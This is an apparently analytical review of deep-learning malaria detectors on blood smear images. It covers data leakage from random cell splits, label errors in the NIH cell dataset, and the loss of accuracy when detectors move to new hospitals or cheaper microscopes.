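| Network | Weights | Random cell split | Patient-separated split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 96.15% | 95.90 ± 1.19% | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | 96.90% | 96.51 ± 0.51% | 0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 million | 97.22% | 96.75 ± 0.60% | 0.47 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 89,000 | 96.69% | 95.83 ± 0.71% | 0.86 |
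| SingleStream | 8,000 | 96.28% | 95.37 ± 1.16% | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 340,000 | 97.58% | 96.56 ± 0.36% | 1.02 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.5 million | 97.37% | 96.13 ± 0.80% | 1.24 |
| MalariaNet | 21,000 | 97.06% | 95.61 ± 1.02% | 1.45 |

All eight networks did worse when the images were split by patient. Hou and colleagues base their conclusion on this shared direction rather than on the size of any one gap, and they describe most of the gaps as within the variation between runs. That slightly understates the evidence, since four of the eight gaps, including MalariaNet's own, are larger than the standard deviation reported with them. But three runs are very few, and a 95% interval for MalariaNet's gap, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, extends from about −1 to 4 points.

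The shared direction of the eight results is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks trained on the same data and, with the same three seeds, were tested on the same three sets of patients. One set of difficult slides would lower all eight scores. MalariaNet scored 96.66%, 95.95% and 94.24% in its three runs, and without the third run its gap would be about half as large. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are not independent and rightly refuse to calculate a p-value from eight results out of eight, but they still think the agreement is hard to attribute to chance. The 2018 experiment tested every patient, and its agreement with these results is a better reason to believe them.

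The three large networks pretrained on everyday photographs lost the least. To test whether pretraining had protected them, the team retrained all three from scratch. ResNet-18's gap grew from 0.25 to 0.75 points and MobileNetV2's from 0.39 to 0.97, but EfficientNet-B0's hardly changed. Pretraining had not protected ResNet-50 in 2018 either.

### Design gains that disappeared

Papers on new networks usually use these scores in an ablation study, in which the team removes one part of the network, retrains the rest and treats the loss of accuracy as evidence that the part is useful. MalariaNet has one stream of layers for stain colour, another for shapes at several scales, and a gate that weights the two.

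With a random cell split, the full network beat four simplified versions by 0.37 to 0.78 points. Anyone reading those figures would conclude that every part was worth having. With patients kept apart, the differences were as follows:

| Simplified version | Lead of the full network, in points |
|---|---|
| Single stream in place of the whole design | +0.24 |
| No stain-colour stream | −0.03 |
| No gate | −0.08 |
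| Shapes at one scale only | +0.07 |

All of these differences are far smaller than the one-point variation between runs, and two of them favour the simpler network. A modified final layer had seemed to add 7 points on images of *P. vivax* from elsewhere, but after patient-separated training the gain was 1.8 points, well within the noise. Hou and colleagues had presented that layer as an advance in an earlier version of their study, and they deserve some credit for publicly withdrawing the claim.

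They conclude that these gains were artifacts of the leak. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the drop in accuracy, because results that vary by a point between runs could hide a real gain of half a point. They do show that splitting cells at random can make a design look better than tests on new patients can confirm.

The ranking of the networks also changed. With the random split, MalariaNet was fourth of eight, just ahead of MobileNetV2, which has a hundred times as many weights. With the split by patient, MalariaNet fell to seventh, MobileNetV2 rose to third, and ResNet-18 rose from last to fifth. Only 1.4 points separate the best network from the worst, so neither ranking means much, and neither does a record on this dataset set by a few tenths of a point.

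*MalariaNet* overstates its novelty. Rajaraman and colleagues had published scores for both splits eight years earlier, and the 2019 ensemble paper also reports keeping patients apart, yet Hou and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had measured how much the leak inflates results on this dataset. Their claim to provide the first patient-separated reference for a detector running on such a chip may hold because of the chip. The new parts are the number of networks, the repeated runs and the ablation study.

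### How large the gap is

Scores in the two papers are 2.7 and 1.5 points lower when images are split by patient instead of by cell. These estimates do not really conflict, because 2.7 lies well inside the interval around MalariaNet's gap of 1.5. The eight gaps in that paper average 0.8 points, and 1.5 is the largest.

The 2018 figure covers all 200 people, but for only one network and with no measure of how much the random-split result could vary by chance. The 2026 figures cover eight networks, but their test sets include at most 90 people. Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Hou and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the training images, which makes a slide's tint a less reliable clue, and the 2018 paper does not mention doing so. If that is the reason, routine colour variation during training already removes some of the leak.

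Splitting cells at random probably adds between one and three points. Scores from patient splits vary less between studies than the gaps between cell-split and patient-split scores do. With patients kept apart, ResNet-50 in 2018 had a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 97.2%, and MalariaNet, a tiny network from a different team, had 93.9% and 97.4%. Excluding the 2019 results, the better networks classify about 96% of cells correctly for new patients in Chittagong, and they miss parasitized cells about twice as often as they wrongly flag uninfected ones.

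Neither experiment shows directly that networks recognise slides. A simple test would be to train a network on uninfected cells alone to identify which patient each cell came from. Another would be to compare the false-alarm rate on healthy people's cells with the rate on infected patients' uninfected cells, under both splits. If the tint of healthy people's slides is an important clue, splitting by patient should raise the rate more on healthy people's cells. The patient lists make both tests possible, but none of these papers reports either.

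A larger limit is that every test image still comes from the hospital that supplied the training images. A gap of one to three points therefore does not show how much accuracy would fall at another hospital.

The same expert also labeled the training and test data in every split, so a network that has learned that expert's mistakes is marked correct each time it repeats one.

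## How labelling practice and label errors change the scores

When a label is wrong, a network's correct answer counts as a mistake. Rahman, Zunair and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Malaria Parasite Detection from Red Blood Cell*, suspected that this had happened to their best network, which made 63 mistakes on 2,756 test cells from the NIH cell dataset. In 29 of those mistakes, the network classified a cell as parasitized when its label said uninfected, and some of these cells looked parasitized. The team showed all 29 to a pathologist, who judged that 11 (38%) did contain parasites.

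Counting those 11 as correct raises the network's accuracy from 97.7% to 98.1%. Rahman and colleagues assume that wrong labels are about as common among the 34 parasitized cells the network missed, but the pathologist did not check those. No one rechecked the 2,693 cells on which the network and the label agreed either, and both could be wrong because the network had learned from the same expert's labels. If the pathologist was right, at least 11 labels are wrong.

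### How readers mark cells, and how often they disagree

A slide reader usually works on a whole microscope view and marks each cell with a dot, a box or an outline. A dot takes one click and records the cell's position and class. An outline also records its shape, but takes much longer to draw. Some teams ask only whether a cell is parasitized, while others also ask for the parasite's life stage.

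Labellers need a rule for doubtful objects. The NIH cell dataset has only two classes, so a healthy cell with a speck of stain counts as uninfected, and a cell with a faint dot that might be a ring-stage parasite must be labelled either infected or uninfected. Other teams let labellers choose "unsure".

The best measurement of disagreement on single cells comes from *Assessment of Expert-Level Automated Detection of Plasmodium falciparum*, for which three microscopists at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control labelled thin smears of *P. falciparum*. One of them, with more than 45 years' experience, marked all 7,645 training images, and the other two marked 500 of them again. The average F1 between pairs of microscopists was 0.924 on those 500 images and 0.954 on the 500 test images. An F1 of 0.924 means that if two microscopists each marked 100 parasitized cells, about 92 would be the same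 cells.

A detector that copied one of these readers perfectly would therefore score only about 0.92 to 0.95 against another. The three readers worked at the same institution and followed the same written guideline, so readers from different hospitals may well agree less.

One of the two figures reported for agreement on whole images is probably wrong. The three readers agreed on 97.5% of the 500 training images, but the paper gives a Fleiss kappa of only 0.459, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa could be that low with 97.5% agreement only if nearly all the images belonged to one class. But the images came in equal numbers from 26 slides, four of which had no parasites, so at least 15% of the images should have been negative and kappa should have been 0.9 or higher.

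Readers disagree far more about life stages. In *Automated detection and staging of malaria parasites from cytological smears* (Davidson, Andradi-Brown and colleagues, 2021), ten malaria researchers labelled *P. falciparum* grown in laboratory cultures. Three people judged the stage of each infected or doubtful cell in the training images, and all three agreed on only 60% of these cells. Most disagreements were about parasites passing from one stage to the next, especially from trophozoite to schizont. Nine percent of all labels were "unsure".

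The team then let readers choose two neighbouring stages at once and averaged their answers on a scale from 1 (ring) to 3 (schizont), which is sensible because the parasite grows continuously. But before that, only one person checked each training image for infected cells, correcting boxes that a model had drawn. If that person overlooked a parasite, the cell never reached the other readers.

Stage labels seem to matter little if the aim is only to find parasites. The Taiwanese team trained its detector with three sets of labels and tested each version on whole images. The AUC was 0.997 with separate stages, 0.987 with rings and older trophozoites merged, and 0.994 with all parasites in one class. The confidence intervals overlap, and the coarsest labels did better than the intermediate ones, so the differences are probably noise.

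### Two corrections of the NIH cell dataset

In 2020, two groups independently rechecked the 27,558 cells. Chakradeo, Delves and Titarenko (2020) released *Malaria dataset (thin blood smear, updated)*, a version that Michael Delves had rechecked because "a relatively large proportion of images was mislabeled". He sorted the images into five folders: parasitized, uninfected, unsure, weird and bad segmentation. The last presumably holds images in which the segmentation program failed to isolate one whole cell.

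The download page for *Malaria dataset (thin blood smear, updated)* does not give the number of images in each folder or the size of the "relatively large proportion". It offers the images in five groups for cross-validation, before and after cleaning. The compressed file is 323 megabytes before cleaning and 306 after, so the cleaning probably removed about one image in twenty. The file sizes do not show how many images moved from one class to the other.

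Anyone could use those two files to train the same network on the labels before and after cleaning, which would be the most direct test of how much the labels affect its scores. *Improving Malaria diagnosis through interpretable customized CNNs architectures* (Ahamed, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy of Chakradeo's network as 98.57% in the text and 98.22% in the table, and does not specify which labels the network used for either figure.

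The other correction is better documented. Fuhad, Tuba and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Based Automatic Malaria Parasite Detection from Blood Smear*, noticed suspicious labels and consulted an expert, who confirmed that some were wrong. Their introduction describes the labels as corrected, but the counts show that the team removed 647 cells labelled parasitized and 750 labelled uninfected, leaving 26,161. Of the 1,397 removed cells, 5.1% of the dataset, some were mislabelled and others only doubtful, but the paper does not give separate counts.

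Fuhad and colleagues removed the cells before splitting the data, so their much-quoted accuracy of 99.23% comes from a cleaned test set. They nevertheless compare it with the 99.5% that Rajaraman and colleagues reported for their 2019 ensemble on all 27,558 cells.

Ahamed and colleagues later used the same cleaned set of 26,161 images and report 99.37% accuracy. Their list of earlier results, which go up to 100%, does not separate those based on the original labels from those based on the corrected ones. The copy that TensorFlow distributes still has the original labels, so two papers that name the "NIH malaria dataset" may have used different labels.

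### How wrong labels limit a score

Suppose a share *e* of the test labels is wrong at random, and a network classifies a share *a* of the cells correctly. The network scores a point when it and the label are both right. In a test with two classes it also scores when both are wrong, because they then give the same wrong answer. So:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a network's true accuracy a is 0.98 and the label error rate e is 0.03, its measured accuracy is 0.9506 + 0.0006, or about 95.1%. A perfect network would score 97%. Random label errors multiply the accuracy gap between any two networks by 1 − 2e, here 0.94, but on average they leave the ranking unchanged.

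Under these assumptions, no network should score above 1 − *e*, except by chance. On a test set of 2,756 cells, chance typically shifts the score by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction when *e* is 3%. A score well above the limit means either that the share of wrong labels is lower than *e* or that the network repeats the labelling errors. It can learn to repeat them if they follow a pattern, for example if the expert usually mistook faint rings for specks of stain.

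If every cell that Fuhad and colleagues set aside had a wrong label, a network that classified every cell correctly would score only 94.9% on the original dataset. Many networks have scored higher, so most of those cells were probably doubtful rather than mislabelled, though part of the difference could come from networks learning to reproduce labelling errors.

The highest published accuracies are hard to explain unless the networks learned some of the label errors. The review *Machine Learning and Its Applications for Protozoal Pathogens and Protozoal Infectious Diseases* lists a network with 99.96% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation on all 27,558 cells, which means its output differed from the label on about 11 cells. Rahman and colleagues' pathologist found 11 wrong labels in a test set one tenth that size. If that rate holds, the whole dataset has at least 110 wrong labels and the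 network matched about a hundred of them, so it scored higher than a network that recognised parasites perfectly would have.

### Errors that go mostly one way

A tired reader is more likely to miss a small ring than to mark one that isn't there, while a nervous beginner may mark specks as parasites. These errors distort different measures. The table shows how they change the measured scores of a detector with a true sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 99.8%, tested on 10,000 red cells of which 400 (4%, as in the NIH field images) are parasitized. It assumes that the reader's errors are unrelated to the detector's.

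| Labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 98.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Reader misses 5% of parasitized cells | 98.0% | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| Reader marks 0.2% of uninfected cells as parasitized | 93.5% | 99.8% | 95.3% |

In the second row, the reader has missed 20 parasitized cells. The detector finds nearly all of them, and each one it finds counts as a false alarm. Specificity barely changes, because there are thousands of uninfected cells, but precision drops by almost five points.

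The drop in the third row comes from a much lower rate of labelling error. Wrongly marking one in every 500 uninfected cells as infected adds 19 false parasites to the labels. The detector correctly ignores them, but they count as misses and lower its measured sensitivity by 4.5 points. On a balanced set such as the NIH cell dataset, an error rate that low would hardly affect the score.

If the human reader and the detector miss the same faint ring-stage parasites, measured sensitivity is higher than true sensitivity, because those parasites are left out of the parasitized class and the remaining ones are easier to find.

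Label errors can be much more common in one class than the other. In a study of screening for diabetic eye disease, *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, graders rechecked images on which the model and the original label disagreed. They overturned 63.6% of the positive labels but only 5.2% of the negative ones. The cells that Fuhad and colleagues set aside were much more evenly divided between the classes, but without knowing how many were mislabelled, we can't tell whether the errors in the NIH cell dataset favour sensitivity or specificity.

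### Leaving out the doubtful cells

Removing mislabelled cells makes a test fairer, but the cells suspected of being mislabelled are mostly those that are hard to read, such as a pale ring or a platelet lying on a red cell. Many of these have the right label, and they are also the cells on which a network is most likely to fail, so removing them makes the test easier.

Setting aside 1,397 cells could have raised Fuhad and colleagues' accuracy considerably. If their network had matched the original label on half of those cells, the rate expected by chance, its accuracy over the whole dataset would have been 96.7% instead of 99.23%. The eight networks that Hou and colleagues tested with a random cell split scored between 96.2% and 97.6%, so the cleaning alone could account for the whole advantage of Fuhad's network. Fuhad's paper gives no result for the removed cells, so the actual effect is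 unknown.

Davidson and colleagues were stricter still. They dropped the "unsure" cells, then counted only the 99% of remaining test cells on which every reader had agreed. The network's accuracy on these was 99.8%. If they had also counted the other 1% and the network had got half of those wrong, its accuracy would have been 99.3% and its error rate more than three times as high. On the cells the accuracy figure excludes because readers disagreed, the network leaned towards "infected", more strongly the more readers had chosen that label, which is reasonable behaviour.

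Papers differ in how they treat the "difficult" cells in BBBC041, the *P. vivax* collection. *MalariAI* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out and calls this standard practice. *Malaria Detection Using Advanced Deep Learning Architecture* counts them all as infected, because a specialist would later check anything suspicious.

The training images contain 441 difficult cells, which is 0.6% of all cells but equal to a fifth of the number that are clearly infected (2,149). Suppose a detector finds 95% of the clearly infected cells and none of the difficult ones. Its sensitivity is 95% if difficult cells don't count as infected and 79% if they do. The collection's own test images contain just five difficult cells, so the rule matters mainly to teams that hold back some of the training images for testing, as Apurba and colleagues did for part of their work.

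Counting doubtful cells as infected is closer to what a cautious clinic would want, although some of them are surely debris. A PCR test cannot identify which doubtful cells contain the parasite, since it only shows whether the patient is infected. Publishing the score both with and without the doubtful cells would be most informative.

### From dots to boxes

Wilm and colleagues tested their new boxes for the NIH field images by training a detector on either the images with outlines or those with the new boxes, then testing it on the other set. The two sets have no patients in common. The figures below are for infected cells, averaged over three training runs.

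| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines, 33 people | New boxes, 160 people | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| New boxes, 160 people | Outlines, 33 people | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The new boxes are good enough to train a detector. An F1 of 0.88 against a single reader's marks is not far below the 0.92 to 0.95 that the Taiwanese readers reached with one another, though on different slides. Wilm and colleagues attribute the better result to having more labels and more consistent ones. The second set has about six times as many infected cells (6,805 against 1,142), so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Separating them would require training on equal numbers of cells from each set.

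The manual corrections were mostly to the boxes, for example where the software had split a white cell into pieces. The classes still came from the dots, so the number of infected cells hardly changed (6,810 dots, 6,805 boxes). If the original reader, probably a single expert, mistook a platelet for a parasite, the new box most likely repeats the mistake.

Wilm and colleagues also conclude that their detector meets the WHO's minimum standard for microscopists, since it finds at least 90% of infected cells. The comparison does not hold because the standard, as they describe it, applies to infected samples rather than individual cells.

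### Cells that nobody marked

If a reader leaves a real cell unlabelled, the training program treats it as background and penalises the detector for drawing a box around it. Over time, the detector learns to ignore such cells. Something like this happened to Wilm and colleagues' detector. Many cells at the edges of the outlined images had no marks, and the version trained on those images missed 81.8% of the "ambiguous" cells in the other images. Most of those cells were also near an edge.

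Apurba and colleagues believe that BBBC041 has the same fault throughout, with labels for all the infected cells but only some of the healthy ones. The Broad Institute states that each cell has a box, and Apurba and colleagues do not count the missing ones. Their evidence is that a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, stopped improving on held-out images after eight passes through the data and later got worse, while its error on the training images kept falling. Ordinary overfitting produces the same pattern. A newer detector, YOLOv8s, then raised the mean average precision (which summarises precision and sensitivity over all thresholds and classes) from 59.0% to 71.2% with the same labels, so missing labels can't have been the main thing holding back the first detector.

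One remedy is to find the cells without labels. A program separates dark pixels from the bright background and calculates how far each dark pixel is from the nearest edge. The points farthest from an edge should be the centres of cells. The program then grows a region from each centre until the region meets its neighbours, a method called watershed segmentation. A network trained on labelled cells then classifies each region.

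The program placed the centre of a region inside 75.95% of the 5,917 labelled cells in the test images. Under the usual stricter rule, where the region's box and the reader's box must share at least half of their combined area, it found 66.9% of the cells, and only 51.4% of its regions matched a labelled cell. The complete system's average precision was 29.1% for infected cells of any stage, and its mean over the separate stages was 8.7%. That mean is far below the scores of both ordinary detectors, although those were scored on different images and also on healthy cells.

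Apurba and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the irregular shape of the regions, which fit rectangular boxes badly. Shape explains some of the gap, since the program located 83% of the infected cells under a looser overlap rule. The 98.36% accuracy in their abstract is for cells cut out using the readers' own boxes. Calling every cell healthy would score nearly as well, because 97.2% of the labelled cells are healthy red cells. The network was right 78% of the time on rings.

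They also trained a network to find cells using the supposedly incomplete labels, and split touching cells with the same watershed method. The network found slightly fewer cells than the label-free program (62.9%), but 83.3% of its regions matched a label, so its F1 was higher, at 0.72 against 0.58. On these figures, training on the labels improved detection overall, even if some cells were unlabelled.

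Incomplete labels would, however, make the comparison unreliable. The network may have learned to skip the healthy cells that the readers skipped, while the label-free program loses precision whenever it correctly finds one. An expert would have to mark every cell in at least some of the 120 test images to find out how many of the program's unmatched regions are real cells.

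## The same detector at another hospital, before and after adding local images

Guillon and colleagues trained a detector on whole microscope views from Chittagong, then ran it on thin smears from three other hospitals, labelled A, B and C. Hospital C is in an area where malaria is endemic. All the photographs came from a smartphone attached to a microscope at 1,000× magnification, so they are more alike than photographs from many clinics would be. The infected patients in Chittagong all had *P. falciparum*, but the other collections include several species, which the team treated as one.

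### Recognising the hospital

Before testing the detector, the team checked whether a network could identify which hospital an image came from. They took 100 parasite-containing images from Chittagong and Hospital A, cropped each to its centre so that size and orientation would not reveal the site, and trained a ResNet-50 to classify them by site. The network was right 95% of the time, compared with 42% for a model that guesses.

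So something in the images is specific to the site. It could be the stain, the lamp, the phone or the mix of species, and the check cannot separate these. The check also does not prove that the difference affects a parasite detector, which could in principle work equally well whatever the tint of the slide.

### A fall that cell accuracy hides

The detector performed worse at Hospital A than on Chittagong patients outside the training set. Sensitivity per cell fell from 79.6% to 38.8%, and accuracy on whole images fell from 89.2% to 66.2%. Accuracy per cell fell only from 99.08% to 97.89%, so a reader who saw only that measure would miss most of the decline.

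Cell accuracy barely falls because only about 2.9% of the cells at Hospital A were infected. The 41-point loss in sensitivity therefore lowers accuracy by 1.2 points (41 × 0.029), which accounts for the entire fall.

The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply the share of infected cells at each site. The table shows how little the detector's accuracy exceeds that of a program that calls every cell uninfected:

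| | Chittagong | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected cells (calculated) | 3.4% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Cell accuracy if every cell is called uninfected | 96.6% | 97.1% | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Cell accuracy of the detector | 99.1% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Cell sensitivity of the detector | 79.6% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 52.4% |
| Image accuracy of the detector | 89.2% | 66.2% | 83.8% | 80.7% |

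The detector's image accuracy at Hospital A is lower than that of a program that called every image positive. Such a program would be right 70% of the time, because 218 of the 311 test images contain parasites.

At Hospital C, the problem was false alarms. The detector flagged 91% of the images with parasites, slightly more than in Chittagong, but it also flagged about half of the 15 images without any. The 91% may include false alarms too, because an infected image counts as correctly flagged even if the detector missed every parasite and marked a speck of stain instead. If false alarms are as common in infected images as in clean ones, the detector found a parasite in only about 82% of the infected images.

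### Adding images from Hospital A

The team then trained one model jointly, from the start, on the 665 training images from Chittagong and 671 from 44 patients at Hospital A. They kept Hospital A's 24 test patients out of the training set, and Hospitals B and C supplied no training images. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the original detector and the figure after it is for the jointly trained one.

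| | Chittagong | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell sensitivity | 79.6 → 78.6% | 38.8 → 68.6% | 62.1 → 68.6% | 52.4 → 55.1% |
| Image sensitivity | 88.8 → 90.7% | 58.5 → 92.5% | 83.6 → 83.6% | 91.4 → 93.2% |
| Image specificity | 90.0 → 89.0% | 84.1 → 90.8% | 86.7 → 86.7% | 49.3 → 58.7% |
| Image accuracy | 89.2 → 90.1% | 66.2 → 92.0% | 83.8 → 83.8% | 80.7 → 84.4% |

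At Hospital A, the number of misclassified test images fell from about 105 to about 25 after local images were added. The new detector still missed three in ten infected cells, but most infected images contain several such cells, and detecting one is enough to classify the image as infected.

The gain from joint training probably came from the origin of the added images, even though they also doubled the size of the training set. If the original detector had simply had too few training images, the added ones should have raised its sensitivity in Chittagong as well, but they did not.

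Hospital A's results support the claim that local images help at the hospital they come from. Only Hospitals B and C, which supplied no training images, can test whether more varied training also helps elsewhere. Their cell sensitivity rose by 6.5 and 2.7 points, but both gains are smaller than the standard deviation between versions of the same detector, which was 12 to 15 points. Image accuracy did not change at Hospital B, and at Hospital C the gain amounts to about two images out of 59. Guillon and colleagues suggest that joint training can make the detector more robust to differences between sites. The best evidence for this is that the share of uninfected cells wrongly flagged at Hospital B fell from 1.08% to 0.50%. The small gains don't refute the idea, because one additional hospital adds little variety.

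The samples are small, with only 14 patients at Hospital C. The team trained five versions of each detector on different portions of the data. The original detector's cell sensitivity at Hospital A had a standard deviation of 14.6 points across its five versions, but that variation is too small to explain the 30-point gain there.

The paper lists 200 test images for Hospital B, half of them with parasites, but the published image-level figures instead fit a test of 64 images, 61 with parasites and three without. If the test used only those 64, the specificity of 86.7% rests on three images, and calling every image positive would have been right for 95% of them, well above either detector.

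### How few images are enough

To find out how many local images a hospital needs, the team repeated the joint training with 5, 20, 50, 100 and 200 images from Hospital A. Sensitivity improved noticeably with 20 images, for both cells and whole images. With 200, it had almost levelled off and was close to the result with all 671 images.

Guillon and colleagues say that a clinic in an endemic area can collect 200 images fairly quickly. But their later paper describes these 200 as a random sample, and Hospital A had about 15 training images for each of its 44 patients, so the sample would include images from nearly every patient. A clinic that took 15 images of each new patient would reach 200 after about 13 patients, with much less variety in the blood and staining.

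The team also tried fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished detector on a smaller set of new images. They used 200 images from Hospital A and compared retraining the whole network with retraining only parts of it. Retraining only the last layer worked well and gave the most consistent results. This suggests that the filters learned in Chittagong already respond to parasites in Hospital A's images, and that much of the error comes from how the last layer turns those responses into a score.

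The decision threshold probably also contributes. Guillon and colleagues observe that the detector's confidence is lower on images from a new site, so their fixed threshold of 0.5 discards some true parasites. Even without a change of site, Dehbi and colleagues reduced the number of missed parasitized cells by about two thirds when they lowered their threshold on Chittagong cells.

But lower confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the share of uninfected cells wrongly flagged at Hospital A rose from 0.23% to 0.35%. If every score had simply dropped, that share would have fallen. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed parasites but cause even more false alarms. The team published no results at other thresholds and left calibration at each hospital to future work, so nobody knows how much of the loss a clinic could recover without retraining.

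### Five sites in sequence

A year later, in *Towards Field-Ready AI-based Malaria Diagnosis* (Guillon, Biga and colleagues, 2025), the same group tested detection on images from five sites, one after another. This time the first training images came from one of the group's own partner sites. The second site has 193 patients and 965 images, the same numbers as the NIH field images, so it must be Chittagong. Sensitivity per cell fell from nearly 80% at the first site to less than 40% in Chittagong.

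In 2024 the group had seen almost the same fall in the opposite direction, from Chittagong to Hospital A. Difficult slides at Hospital A therefore can't fully explain the fall, because Chittagong's slides are just as hard for a detector trained elsewhere. The fall comes from the mismatch between the training images and those at the new hospital. Two later versions of the detector, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, did worse at new sites than YOLOv5.

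The group then trained the detector on each site in turn. A network trained only on the newest images tends to lose what it learned from earlier ones. One remedy, called replay, is to mix in stored images from each earlier site, here up to 125 per site. The group chose these either at random or by taking those on which the detector was least confident. The table gives the averages over all five sites after training on the last one.

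| Training | Cell sensitivity | Image sensitivity | Image specificity | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site only | 57.2% | 79.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| Replay of random images | 80.9% | 97.9% | 50.2% | 74.5% |
| Replay of low-confidence images | 72.0% | 95.0% | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Joint training on all sites | 84.3% | 97.2% | 55.5% | 78.5% |

Two other methods stored no old images and discouraged large changes to the network during training. Their cell sensitivity was 24.2% and 54.8%, both lower than that of the detector that never trained on the later sites. Cell accuracy did not reflect these differences in sensitivity, since it stayed between 97% and 99% for every method.

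Training on local images greatly reduced the number of missed parasites but did little to reduce false alarms. Even after joint training on all five sites, the detector flagged almost half of the parasite-free images. Guillon and colleagues prefer replaying low-confidence images because it has the best balance at image level, although it misses more infected cells than random replay. This ranking is uncertain because the tests at the last two sites include only four and five patients, yet each site counts as much in the average as Chittagong does.

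Every site in that average had supplied training images by the end, so these results again concern local images. The group could also have tested the other claim by reporting sensitivity at each new site before the detector trained on it, to show whether it improved as the number of earlier sites grew. They published only a "forward transfer" score, which compares accuracy at the next site with that of a network with random weights.

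### Thick smears from two other sources

Shewajo and Fante (2023), in *Tile-based microscopic image processing for malaria screening using a deep learning approach*, ran a similar before-and-after test on thick smears, also using training images from Chittagong. Shrinking a 4,032 × 3,024-pixel photograph to fit the network makes the tiny parasites almost disappear, so Shewajo and Fante cut each photograph into overlapping tiles, ran the detector on every tile and merged the results. On 30 held-out Chittagong patients, sensitivity per parasite was 95.3% and average precision was 87.1%.

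They then tested the detector on two collections from elsewhere, one of low-resolution images from 133 people and the other from Mulago hospital in Uganda. Afterward, they fine-tuned it on a mixture of the Chittagong images and part of each new collection.

| | Sensitivity | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution images | 75.1 → 94.7% | 57.8 → 83.4% |
| Uganda | 86.3 → 96.3% | 71.1 → 73.1% |

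These gains agree with those at Hospital A, but the comparison is less strict. The earlier scores cover all 1,182 and 930 images in the two collections, while the later ones cover only 118 and 100 held-out images, which may have been easier. Shewajo and Fante split the Chittagong images by patient but do not say that they did so for the other two collections. The low-resolution set has about nine images per person, so an ordinary random split would put other images from nearly every test patient in the training set.

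In Uganda, sensitivity rose by ten points while average precision rose by only two. Perhaps fine-tuning mostly made the detector mark more objects, which added both correct detections and false positives. Shewajo and Fante acknowledge that false positives remain common. On 1,141 images from uninfected people, the detector marked one or two objects per image, so the rule that a single detection makes an image positive would be useless for these thick smears.

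### Single cells from Chittagong to Lausanne

Hou and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how a change of laboratory affects a single-cell classifier. They trained MalariaNet on cells from Chittagong and tested it on *P. falciparum* cells from MP-IDB, the Lausanne collection, so the species stayed the same. Sensitivity fell from 93.9% on new patients in Chittagong to 74.0% on the Lausanne cells, and specificity fell from 97.4% to 82.7%.

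Here the false-alarm rate rose from 2.6% to 17.3%, whereas the errors of Guillon's detector at Hospital A were mostly missed parasites. A clinic can't tell in advance which kind of error a change of site will increase. Part of the rise may have occurred because Hou and colleagues used software to cut the 2,000 uninfected cells out of images of infected blood. They added no Lausanne images to the training set, so there is no figure for the false-alarm rate after adding local images.

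In *An Empirical Evaluation of Convolutional Networks for Malaria Diagnosis*, Loddo, Fadda and Di Ruberto (2022) took eleven networks trained on the Chittagong cells and tested them on *P. falciparum* parasites from MP-IDB. Average accuracy was 60.6% before fine-tuning on part of MP-IDB and 92.6% after. The change of laboratory may not account for the whole 32-point difference.

The two figures measure accuracy on different tasks, however. In Chittagong the networks had learned to separate parasitized cells from uninfected ones. The MP-IDB test images contain no uninfected cells, and the task was to separate ring-stage parasites from later stages, which the networks had not been trained to do. Four of the eleven scored exactly 68.23%, as they would if each gave every cell the same label. Fine-tuning then trained them on another new task, identifying which of four life stages a parasite was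 in.

Training on Chittagong cells may have contributed nothing to the final result. In a separate experiment, Loddo and colleagues trained the same eleven networks on MP-IDB without the Chittagong step, and the best of three versions averaged 91.6% accuracy. That experiment used a different split, so the one-point difference between the two results means little. The tests were also tiny. The published averages and standard deviations after fine-tuning mostly fit rounds of only 39 cells, in which one cell changes the accuracy by 2.6 points.

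### Changing only the microscope

When a detector moves to another hospital, the stain, patients, phone and microscope all change at once. The M5 collection isolates the effect of the microscope by providing matching images from an expensive microscope and a cheap one. Sultani and colleagues score detectors by mean average precision, which here counts a detection as correct only if it gives the right location and life stage of the parasite.

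The study's best detector, Faster R-CNN, was trained on images from the expensive microscope at 1,000× magnification. It scored 66.8% on test images from that microscope and 17.1% on images of the same regions from the cheap one. At 400×, the scores were 61.1% and 26.7%. The patients, stain and parasites were the same, so the loss must come from the optics, apart from small errors in copying the labels across and a somewhat narrower view. A clinic could therefore lose most of a detector's performance by buying a cheaper microscope, even if its slides stayed the same.

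Detectors also do worse at a magnification they weren't trained on, especially when it is lower. On the expensive microscope, a detector trained at 1,000× fell from 66.8% to 31.3% when tested at 400×, while one trained at 400× lost only about four points at 1,000×. According to the team, networks trained on sharp images rely on fine texture that blurrier images lack, and training on less detailed images prevents this. If so, deliberately blurring some training images should help, but the team did not test that.

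The team tried to adapt the detector using unlabelled images from the cheap microscope. At 400×, three general-purpose adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation. The team's own method uses a network that makes each sharp image look like one from the cheap microscope, so the expert's labels still apply. With two further training terms that match images of the same region, the score at 1,000× rose from 17.1% to 37.5%, recovering about 40% of the loss. It is unknown how much of the rest is recoverable, because the team did not train a detector on labelled images from the cheap microscope.

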